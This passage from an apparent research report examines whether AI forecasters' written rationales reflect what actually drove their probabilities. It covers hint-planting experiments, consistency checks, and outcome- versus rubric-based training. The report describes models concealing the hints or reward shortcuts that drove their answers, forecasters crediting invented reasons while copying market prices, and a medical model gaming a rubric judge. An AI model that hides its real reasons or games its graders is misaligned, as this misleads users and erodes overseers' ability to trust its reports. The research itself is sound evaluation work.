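Memory may account for a large share of right answers in a careless backtest. GPT-5.4 got about 54 of *WorldReasoner*'s 65 older questions right without tools. It would have got about 34 right at the accuracy it had on newer questions. The other 20, or 37% of the 54, may have come from memory, though the older questions may also have been easier.

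Many of the other faults may have little effect on the forecast. Although GPT-5.4 tends to overstate factors, its forecasts in Cao and colleagues' harness were more accurate than the market prices on Polymarket's stock questions, with a Brier score of 0.095 against 0.127. Overstated reasons for yes and no can cancel out, and a factor with a multiplier close to 1 barely moves the forecast even if its direction is wrong.

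## Experiments on whether the stated reasons drive the forecast

An audit can find a fault in a model's reasoning, but it can't show whether the model would have made a different forecast without that fault. To find out, researchers have to change something and ask again. They can plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it, or remove a stated reason and see whether the probability changes. They can also ask logically linked questions and check whether the answers are consistent.

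Most experiments of this kind use exam questions, maths problems or other tasks with known answers. Only a few use forecasts.

### Planting a cue

Suppose a researcher asks a model twice whether Norland's budget will pass, and the second prompt adds that a well-known professor expects the vote to fail. The forecast drops from 80% to 55%. A faithful rationale would mention the professor's view instead of attributing the drop to the farmers' threat, which was in both prompts.

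A failure like this is strong evidence that the rationale is unfaithful, unless the forecast dropped by chance. A pass is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that disclosed one cue may not disclose others, and the rest of its rationale may not have influenced the forecast.

The main study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). It tested two reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, on multiple-choice exam questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than traces that acknowledged it.

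Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewards only the outcome. Young reports that this made traces slightly more faithful, but the gains soon levelled off. When a hint offered a shortcut to the reward, models learned to use it more but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A forecaster in training could use a market price as a similar shortcut.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or lesser-known models whose weights are public, again with exam questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, the LLM judge, classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model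 size.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

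The two hints that models acknowledged least are also the most like the information forecasters often have, such as their own earlier forecasts and experts' opinions.

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. A sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it 186 times in about 6,000 runs. If a similar number of switches in the first row were unrelated to the hint, the models had no influence to acknowledge in those runs. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

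The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's other method searched for key words first and sent only unclear cases to three LLM judges. It gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% in the Anthropic study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgement was broader.

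Models often mentioned the hint in their traces but left it out of their final answers. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned it, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. People reading a forecast usually see only the final rationale, so a high rate in the traces may offer little reassurance.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two small models on graduate-level science questions. Among answers that a hint had changed, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. They also define three properties that a faithful trace needs, where P is the prompt, C is the trace and A is the answer:

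- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once we know the trace, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose a model copies a market price of 80%, while giving only the budget record and the farmers as reasons in its trace. Those reasons could support anything from 70% to 85%, so the trace isn't quite sufficient. It is also incomplete, because someone who knew the price could predict the forecast much better than someone who had only the trace.

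Jia and colleagues also changed how training updates a model, to discourage the model from going straight from prompt to answer. In arithmetic and code-repair tasks, this change made models' use of shortcuts more visible in their traces.

The closest forecasting experiment is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). It tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast, which receives news articles with each question and gives a short answer with a probability. The researchers added one misleading article, written by a Claude model, to each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of them, mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence on 14.7%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5% (12 questions).

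These rationales were mostly faithful but badly grounded, because the model openly relied on an invented source. The 2.5% figure is lenient, since a question passed if any of its three runs mentioned the article. Of the individual runs that adopted the evidence, 3.8% didn't mention it.

The result may not extend to market prices. The forecaster was asked to reason from the articles, so it was natural for it to cite them. Young also describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Market prices are usually helpful, unlike fake articles, so a forecaster may be less likely to acknowledge using them.

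### Removing or altering a reason

The simplest version of this test alters one step of a trace and checks whether the final answer changes. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) counts a step as faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful otherwise.

That rule is too strict when reasons overlap. If a Norland rationale cites both the budget record and the market price, the model could still forecast 80% if only one of them were deleted. An unchanged forecast therefore proves that the deleted reason wasn't needed, but not that the model ignored it. If the forecast changes, the deleted text had some effect, but deleting any other passage might have changed it too. A good test also includes deleting random passages for comparison.

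*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested whether deleting the evidence a model cites changes its forecast of whether a clinical trial will be completed or stop early. Two models read 250 trial protocols and gave a probability for each, with up to five quotations as evidence. Deleting the passages that DeepSeek-v4-flash cited moved its forecast 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages. For GPT-5.6-terra the ratio was 1.2. On 37% of protocols, DeepSeek's probability didn't change at all. The ratios were higher, between 1.8 and 1.9, when the models estimated how many people would take part.

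Between 16% and 19% of the models' quotations did not appear in the protocol. Neither model was good at predicting whether a trial would be completed. Their balanced accuracy, which gives completed and stopped trials equal weight, was 61% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Better forecasters might rely more on the evidence they cite.

Shen also gave the models evidence from past trials, such as a note that trials requiring laboratory confirmation of cancer had stopped early more often than usual. These notes raised DeepSeek's balanced accuracy on trial completion by about 10 points. When Shen reversed the direction of every note, accuracy fell 18 points below its level without any notes. DeepSeek's forecasts therefore depended heavily on the reasons it was given, but only weakly on the reasons it picked out itself. Reversing the notes hardly changed GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy.

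Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from 354 questions and ran each version three times. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the average stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the wording of the trace changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt.

Noise could explain some of these cases. If the probability has a standard deviation of five points between runs of the same prompt, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/3), or 4.1 points. That difference would exceed five points about 22% of the time even if the article had no effect. This would account for about 290 of the 1,303 cases, with no reason for the trace to change in any of them. The test also measures wording instead of meaning, so it can miss a small edit that removes a decisive fact.

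Changes in the model's internal activity tracked changes in its forecast more closely than changes in its trace did. The researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads this activity, to predict whether an answer would be right. Changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, compared with 0.22 for changes in the trace. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because only the first includes the fake articles.

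In a more drastic test, Sarfati and colleagues removed the whole reasoning trace, making a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer immediately. On the main test questions, its answer matched the one it usually gave with reasoning 67% of the time, and it stated nearly the same confidence. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time.

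The 67% may understate how much the model had settled its answer in advance, because its answers also vary between runs when it reasons. In the smaller model, between 30% and 66% of runs gave the most common answer, depending on the randomness setting. General-purpose models may benefit more from reasoning, however. In Metaculus's comparison, the bot with the higher reasoning setting won in all eight pairs.

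Results outside forecasting vary even more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual reasoning steps were necessary for models' answers on sentiment and maths tasks. Steps were necessary less than 18% of the time for most general-purpose models. On maths problems, the figure was 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini. A low figure isn't always a fault, since a model may be able to judge the tone of a film review without the steps it writes.

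The model can also propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Using rationales to guide the edits made them more like the ones people would choose, but less faithful, because they changed the model's decision less often.

The prompt in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) already collects what this test would need, because it has the model state what would have to be true for it to change its forecast. When a model writes that it would raise its Norland forecast to 86% if the farmers withdrew their threat, a tester could add an article reporting the withdrawal and ask for the forecast again.

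### Asking linked questions

If a model gives event A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.5, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. If the model has to buy bets at those prices, an opponent can sell it a $0.60 ticket that pays $1 if A happens and a $0.50 ticket that pays $1 if A doesn't. The opponent collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, a guaranteed profit known as arbitrage.

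Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use arbitrage to measure how badly forecasts conflict. Their opponent trades in a market with logarithmic payoffs, which treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious. For forecasts p for A and q for "not A", the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" 0.5, V is about 0.01, the threshold for a failed check. If it gives them 0.89 and 0.01, V is about 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the second is worse because "not A" should have a probability of 0.11 if 0.89 is right for A, and the model gave it 0.01.

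Paleka and colleagues applied ten rules of this kind, such as giving the same answer to a reworded question. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks that compared a question with its opposite. Across 14 model set-ups, the overall arbitrage measure correlated at 0.62 with the Brier score, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.49 on questions written from news articles.

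This is useful because testers can check consistency on the day of the forecast, even for questions about 2028. But 14 set-ups is a small sample, and stronger models may do better at both consistency and accuracy. The correlation with the Brier score also varies a lot between rules. For the check on conditional forecasts, which should satisfy P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B), it was 0.92 on the platform questions. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

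Newer models still fail these checks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions along with logically related ones. The probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening typically added up to about 22 points above or below 100% (root-mean-square error). Much of this was random variation, and averaging ten runs per question cut the typical error to about 11 points.

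Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The larger win can't be more likely than the smaller one, so we could make the forecasts consistent by changing both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast worse, because it was already right.

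Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the numbers. They tested several versions.

| Version | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% |
| No penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of linked questions | −8.9% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% |

The second and third rows suggest that most of the improvement came from rereading the reasoning rather than from making the forecasts consistent. The reasoning evidently contained information that the first forecast hadn't used well. That makes it useful but doesn't show that it is faithful, because well-researched text could help a second model even if the first model's forecast didn't depend on it.

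Coherence is necessary for sound reasoning because the same evidence can't justify both 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite. However, if a model answers the two questions separately and its searches turn up different articles, each forecast may be sound given what the model read, and the fault lies in the research.

A coherent forecaster can still give unfaithful reasons. A model that copies the market price will give Norland's budget an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, but cite the farmers as its reason both times. A coherent forecaster's reasoning can also be unsound. A model that thinks a timely budget is "due" may give the same two numbers. A model that answers 50% to every question also passes the checks on opposites and reworded questions.

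Contradictory answers can reveal unfaithful reasoning if we also compare the reasons given for them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether Norland's budget will pass, citing the past record, and also says yes when asked whether it will fail, citing the farmers. A general tendency to say yes would explain both answers better than either argument.

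### Three experiments on forecasts

It is still unclear whether having to write a rationale changes a forecast. The forecasting test that skipped the reasoning trace comes closest to testing this, but it removed all of the model's reasoning, not just the explanation for readers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* varied the instructions for how to reason. In the 2011–2015 tournament, people judged on their rationales wrote more but were no more accurate.

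Whether the stated reasons drive the forecast may depend on the order of the output. The prompt in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* puts the rationale first and the probability last, while Yuan and colleagues' prompt for GPT-5.1 lists the probability first. If the model fills in the fields in that order, the written reasoning can't have produced the number, although the model may have reasoned privately beforehand.

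A direct experiment would ask a model for forecasts in three formats: a probability alone, a rationale followed by a probability, and a probability followed by a rationale. The evidence and the private reasoning setting would be the same for all three. Running each version several times would show whether the forecasts differ, even before the questions resolve. Testing whether one version is more accurate would take hundreds of resolved questions.

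Models may also be able to justify a probability that someone gives them, though nobody appears to have tested this. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale for a choice doesn't identify what caused it. A researcher could give a model the Norland evidence and ask it to defend 40%, 60% or 80%, without saying where the number came from. Judges who didn't know which number was the model's own would then grade the rationales for soundness. If the rationale for 40% scored as well as the one for 80%, a good grade would not be evidence for the number.

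Market prices are the most practical case. The Forecasting Research Institute's runs with and without prices showed that they clearly affect some systems' scores. *AIA Forecaster* reports a backtest on market questions in which the price alone had a Brier score of 0.096, and the system with access to the price scored 0.075. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which covers markets on what companies will mention in earnings calls, models were better calibrated when they treated the price as a starting point to evaluate. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether hiding the price changes a model's forecast but not its stated reasons.

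The harness in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* has a switch that shows or hides the market price. A researcher could use saved pages to keep the other evidence fixed, then run each question with no price, the real price and a false price. If lowering Norland's price from 80% to 60% moves the average forecast from 80% to 68%, the forecast moves 0.6 points for each point of price.

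The rationales pass if they cite the price as a basis for the forecast, and are unfaithful if they give the same reasons for 68% as for 80% and never mention the price. The model might also describe the farmers' threat as more serious when the price is lower, although the news about them hasn't changed. Readers of a single rationale would see a forecast that fits its reasons, and only a comparison between runs would reveal that the model had fitted the reasons to the price.

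## Training forecasters on outcomes or on graded reasoning

Developers can train a forecaster with outcome-only rewards or rubric rewards. An outcome-only reward depends only on how the forecast scored once the event resolved, while a rubric reward is an LLM judge's grade of the reasoning behind the forecast. Outcome-only rewards have made forecasts more accurate, but they leave that reasoning unchecked. Rubric rewards check it, but they can also reinforce whatever writing the judge grades highly, even when the reasoning is poor.

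### How outcome-only training works

Most of these projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method that compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a developer trains a model on the Norland question after the vote, but lets it read only articles from before 1 December. One round goes like this:

1. The model answers the question several times, searching and reasoning afresh each time.
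2. The developer looks up the outcome and gives each attempt a reward equal to minus its Brier score.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that everything it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and everything it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

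The table shows the advantages for four attempts. The last column assumes that the budget really had an 80% chance of passing.

| Forecast | Advantage if the budget passes | Advantage if it fails | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | 0.215 | −0.025 |
| 70% | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| 80% | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.015 |
| 90% | 0.065 | −0.235 | 0.005 |

The budget passed, so this round of training reinforces the 90% forecast most, although 80% was the better forecast. Over many similar questions, training reinforces the 80% forecasts most, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

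GRPO normally has one more step, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This does no harm in mathematics, where an answer is simply right or wrong, but it can distort probabilities. In the Norland example, the standard deviation is 0.057 if the budget passes and 0.168 if it fails, so the division makes the lesson from a pass count about three times as much as it should relative to the lesson from a failure. *AlphaBet* includes a proof that the model then learns a distorted target, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation for that outcome:

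(0.8 ÷ 0.057) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 0.057 + 0.2 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 0.92

The model's forecast would drift towards 92% for an event with an 80% chance. With other sets of attempts, the same step can make forecasts too cautious. In *AlphaBet*'s experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was the right one.

Developers can also train models on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day and stores the model's attempts. When an event resolves, the system fills in the rewards and updates the model. This rules out leaked outcomes, but training has to wait for events to resolve. Training on resolved questions is faster but carries the same leakage risks as a backtest.

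### What outcome-only training has achieved

*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model that runs its own searches, on 1,028 events from Polymarket. All of them resolved after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome it rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These scores are high because the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every option, and many questions had several options. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model before this training was only slightly better than uniform guessing.

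Experiments that swapped evidence and readers between models showed that the gain came from both finding better evidence and drawing better probabilities from the same evidence. The second skill is part of what makes a forecast sound, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning connects the evidence to the probability.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a model called OpenForecaster8B on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. OpenForecaster8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model, on 302 questions from May to August 2025.

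The researchers' experiments show how easily a reward can train the wrong behavior. More than 40% of the questions they first selected contained their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

The other experiment compared two rewards. The model gave one answer with a probability q, and the first reward was 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right and −q² if it was wrong. Under this reward, a model with a 10% chance of being right can expect only 0.01 for a guess stated with 10% confidence, barely more than the 0 for a guess stated with no confidence. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When Chandak and colleagues added one point for every right answer, the expected reward for the same guess rose to 0.11 and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The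 extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still did best by stating its true confidence.

Outcome training had mixed effects on the coherence of the model's forecasts. On the arbitrage measure, where lower is better, the average over ten consistency checks improved from 0.031 to 0.026, but the check that compares an event with its opposite worsened from 0.043 to 0.063. A model can therefore become more accurate overall while its forecasts become less consistent on one of the simplest tests of sound reasoning.

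Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small Qwen models on resolved questions, but the models ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes and tested this explanation with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. A model trained on the true answers got about 75% of the problems right. For another model, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so an answer of 70 became 100 seven times in ten. That model got about 65% right, slightly less than a model rewarded only for its formatting.

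Levy therefore switched to rewarding forecasts for matching Polymarket prices. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Matching prices is a different skill from predicting outcomes, and a model could get nearly full marks by copying the current price if it appeared in the briefing. Levy later found the price, or a figure close to it, in 8 of 1,024 briefings, too few to explain the result. Levy also thought noise explained the weaker results in an earlier paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), by Turtel and colleagues.

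The later successes suggest that noisy outcomes make training harder but don't prevent it. *AlphaBet* used a much larger model, and Chandak and colleagues used far more questions. Both left out the division by the standard deviation, which Levy kept and later regretted keeping.

The main results of all three projects concern answers and probabilities, not rationales. In Levy's one example of bad grounding, a briefing wrongly described a ceasefire question as already settled, and the trained model forecast 100% while the market price was below 1%. Chandak and colleagues publish examples of how their model's reasoning changed during training. In one, the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one while reasoning about its Brier score. These few examples can't show whether rationales in general became more or less sound, and neither Levy nor Chandak and colleagues tested whether the rationales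 were faithful.

### Whether outcome rewards teach unfaithful rationales

Chai and colleagues warn that outcome-only rewards may reinforce shortcuts. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, make a similar complaint about models that answer factual questions. Applied to forecasting rationales, the argument has four premises:

1. The reward ignores the text. An 80% forecast for Norland's budget earns −0.04 when the budget passes, whether the rationale is honest or invented.
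2. Training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including steps that contributed nothing or were wrong. As Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain, a reward that arrives only at the end can't show which steps deserve the credit.
3. Shortcuts can raise the score. Copying a market price would have beaten the forecasts of most systems on ForecastBench.
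4. The model still has to produce reasons, and it already knows how to write a confident analysis.

The conclusion is that readers will get convincing accounts of reasoning that didn't produce the forecast.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of GRPO, but it omits that the model also uses the text to work out its forecast. If careful reasoning leads to better forecasts, attempts that use it will earn higher rewards on average, and training will reinforce it. Chandak and colleagues note that this works poorly on yes-or-no questions, where bad reasoning still leads to the right answer about half the time.

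The larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A model that copies the market price can give a faithful rationale by writing "I relied mainly on the market price". The reward gives it no reason to either disclose or hide its use of the price.

A strong reply is that grading the text can favour text that only looks good, which an outcome-only reward can't do because it ignores the text. Suppose two attempts both copy 80% from the market. One admits this, and the other falsely credits the budget record and the farmers' threat. An outcome-only reward gives both −0.04. A judge who prefers independent analysis might give the honest rationale 0.4 and the false one 0.8, and training would then teach the model to write the false one.

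Outcome-only training therefore neither rewards nor penalises faithfulness, while a badly designed rubric discourages it. Outcome-only training can still leave readers worse off by making concealment more common, even though no part of the reward favours it. Suppose a model uses the market price in 20% of its forecasts and discloses this half the time, so that 10% of its rationales hide its use of the price. If training raises that use to 60% and the model still discloses it half the time, 30% of its rationales will hide it.

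The available evidence suggests that outcome training neither rewards nor penalizes faithful reasoning traces. In Anthropic's hint experiments, outcome training at first made traces slightly more faithful, but models that learned to exploit a planted shortcut rarely mentioned it.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that the effect of outcome rewards depends on the model. They trained models on as few as eight maths problems. A Llama model came close to its maximum training reward after 55 training steps, and its score on a separate maths test rose by 10.8 points. A Qwen model already trained extensively in maths took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. The models that learned the training problems fastest often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support them. First training a Llama base model on written-out reasoning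 made its reasoning support its answers better and helped it learn more general skills.

Rahman and colleagues call this property "faithfulness", but it is closer to soundness, because they ask whether the steps justify the answer, not whether the steps caused it. Their results come from maths, science and graph problems. If the results carry over to forecasting, training on outcomes will leave unsound reasoning uncorrected in some models and make reasoning sounder in others.

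Developers who grade reasoning text directly risk making it less informative, because a model can learn to leave out whatever costs it marks.

### The SEIPH rubric

Chai and colleagues graded the text anyway. Besides the 150-trace audit, their paper presents DeepForecaster, a pair of models trained with rubric rewards. In the harness, the model can divide its work into segments by condensing its findings into a short record, and an LLM judge grades each segment. The judge does not see the outcome and is instructed not to make its own forecast.

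The rubric, SEIPH, has five dimensions with three criteria each, and the judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The table shows how the judge might mark the Norland calculation at the start of this report's example if the model had done the whole calculation in one segment.

| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Possible marks |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Searches target facts that could change the forecast, and stop when they add little | 2 + 2 + 1 |
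| Evidence | Sources are reliable, current and relevant, and repeated reports don't count twice | 2 + 2 + 2 |
| Inference | The model separates facts from assumptions and considers other scenarios | 2 + 1 + 1 |
| Probability | The probability, and any change in it, fits the evidence | 2 + 1 + 1 |
| History | The record keeps the evidence, conflicts and uncertainty without distorting them | 2 + 2 + 1 |

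The probability loses marks because the model guessed the multiplier for the farmers' threat. Each dimension's score is its marks divided by six, and U is the average of the five scores. Here U is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The reward for the segment is

r = U if there is no critical violation, and r = −1 if there is one

The critical violations are invented or untraceable facts, a distorted record, forecasting the wrong event or date, leaked outcomes, and invalid probabilities. If the Norland rationale had cited an agreement the farmers never signed, its reward would have been −1, however good the rest was.

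This penalty can deter inventing facts even if the judge misses most of them. Suppose an invented fact raises a segment's reward from 0.6 to 0.8 when the judge misses it. If the judge catches a share c of invented facts, the expected reward for inventing one is 0.8(1 − c) − c, which is less than 0.6 whenever c is above 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 11%.

An invention that the judge misses is harder to catch later, however, because the judge sees only the current segment and the record the model carried into it. It is told to treat that record as valid input and not to infer invention from missing sources. An invented agreement that passes the first check can therefore support every later segment.

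SEIPH mainly grades soundness and grounding. It doesn't test faithfulness, because the judge can see whether the stated reasons fit the forecast but not whether they produced it. However, a model can use market odds without losing marks if it identifies them, which avoids one obvious incentive to give unfaithful reasons.

Chai and colleagues mention one other forecasting project that uses rubrics, UniPat AI's Echo, which chooses different ones for different subjects.

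### How well DeepForecaster forecasts

Chai and colleagues started with Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters. They first trained it on examples of how to use the harness, which another model had filtered to remove those with invented facts or other serious errors. Then they trained it with SEIPH rewards on 680 questions, using GRPO for one version and an older method, PPO, for the other. PPO estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of comparing a group of attempts, as GRPO does.

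They tested the models on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket, all from August and September 2026. They also ran the same rubric training in an ordinary harness, where the model keeps everything in one growing context and gets one grade for the whole trace. For those runs, the paper reports the Polymarket results as differences from the market's score, and the table converts these to Brier scores.

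| Model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, ordinary harness | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With rubric rewards (PPO), ordinary harness | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| With rubric rewards (GRPO), ordinary harness | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3.6 after training on examples, new harness | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| DeepForecaster (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| DeepForecaster (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary harness | 0.184 | 0.205 |
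| Market price at the deadline | – | 0.134 |

The PPO version of DeepForecaster had the best Brier score of any model on both tests, although some of the others are more than 40 times its size. It still did worse than the market.

A reward that never used the outcomes improved the forecasts. This is evidence that process errors reduce accuracy, though the 150-trace audit might suggest they make no difference. The improvement was mostly in the probabilities. On Polymarket, rubric training with PPO lowered the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147, but the number of questions on which the model favoured the right side fell from 98 to 97. All 26 of its forecasts with more than 90% confidence were right.

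The Polymarket test is too small to establish the size of the gain. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.15 per question, the average difference over 126 questions has a standard error of 0.013, which is about as large as the gain from rubric training (0.015) and the gap to the market (0.013). The improvement of 0.041 on ForecastBench is more convincing, although those questions all resolved within about two weeks and some of their outcomes probably shared causes.

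The results also depend heavily on the harness and training method. In the ordinary harness, rubric training with PPO made the Polymarket forecasts worse than the untrained model's. With GRPO, the same rubric did about as well in the ordinary harness as in the new one. Comparing the harnesses doesn't isolate the effect of the memory design, because the models in the new harness had also trained on examples and received a grade for each segment.

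Chai and colleagues prove that grading segments can give a less noisy training signal than waiting for the final result, without changing what the model learns on average. The proof assumes that a segment's grade equals the amount by which the segment raised the expected final reward. If a search improves Norland's expected reward from −0.20 to −0.16, its grade should be 0.04. SEIPH grades how well the model worked, so it could give 0.8 to a careful search that left the expected reward unchanged. The proof therefore supports an ideal rubric, and experiments are needed to show whether SEIPH is close enough to it.

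Chai and colleagues don't appear to have trained the same model in the same harness on outcomes alone, which would be the most useful experiment. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether grading the process works better than scoring the forecasts. The judge, GLM-5.2, may also have passed on some of its own forecasting ability, since it was a stronger forecaster than the untrained Qwen3.6 on Polymarket (0.174 against 0.221). Like the judge in the tournament study, it was shown the probabilities, so it may have favoured those close to its own estimates despite its instructions.

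The paper also doesn't appear to report whether the trained models make fewer of the errors that the audit found. Their traces did get longer, from an average of 41,400 tokens (pieces of words) to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO. Longer traces may reflect more thorough work, but human readers reward length whether or not it goes with accuracy, and the LLM judge might do the same despite its instructions not to.

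### How models game rubrics

The clearest evidence that models exploit rubrics comes from medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to answer patients' questions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria it met.

On new questions, the model's score on this kind of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written to check whether an answer got the important decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care.

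This happened because an answer could make up for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones. A reminder to drink water could add as much to the reward as a correct decision about an emergency, and was much easier to produce. The researchers could see this incentive before any training. When they edited the untrained model's answers, they found that naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

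Cutting the answers by 42% left the doctors' scores about the same, so length was not the main problem. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the doctors' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

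Two LLM judges who saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but they strongly preferred the trained model's creative writing. Forecasting is more like the medical task, because one decision, the probability, matters more than the rest of the answer.

SEIPH has a similar weakness. A segment with full marks in four dimensions and none for its probability gets a reward of 0.8, while one with four marks out of six in every dimension gets 0.67. A single unsupported jump in the probability lowers the reward by at most 0.067 (2 marks out of 30). The −1 penalty stops a model from making up for an invented fact with good marks elsewhere, but a model can still make up for an unsupported probability that way.

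Grouping the criteria wouldn't solve this, because a model could still make up for failing the probability group by scoring well on the other four. A developer could instead treat an unsupported probability as a critical violation. That would require a reliable judge, because it is much harder to tell a bold forecast from an unsupported one than a real agreement from an invented one.

### Rewarding only the steps that the evidence supports

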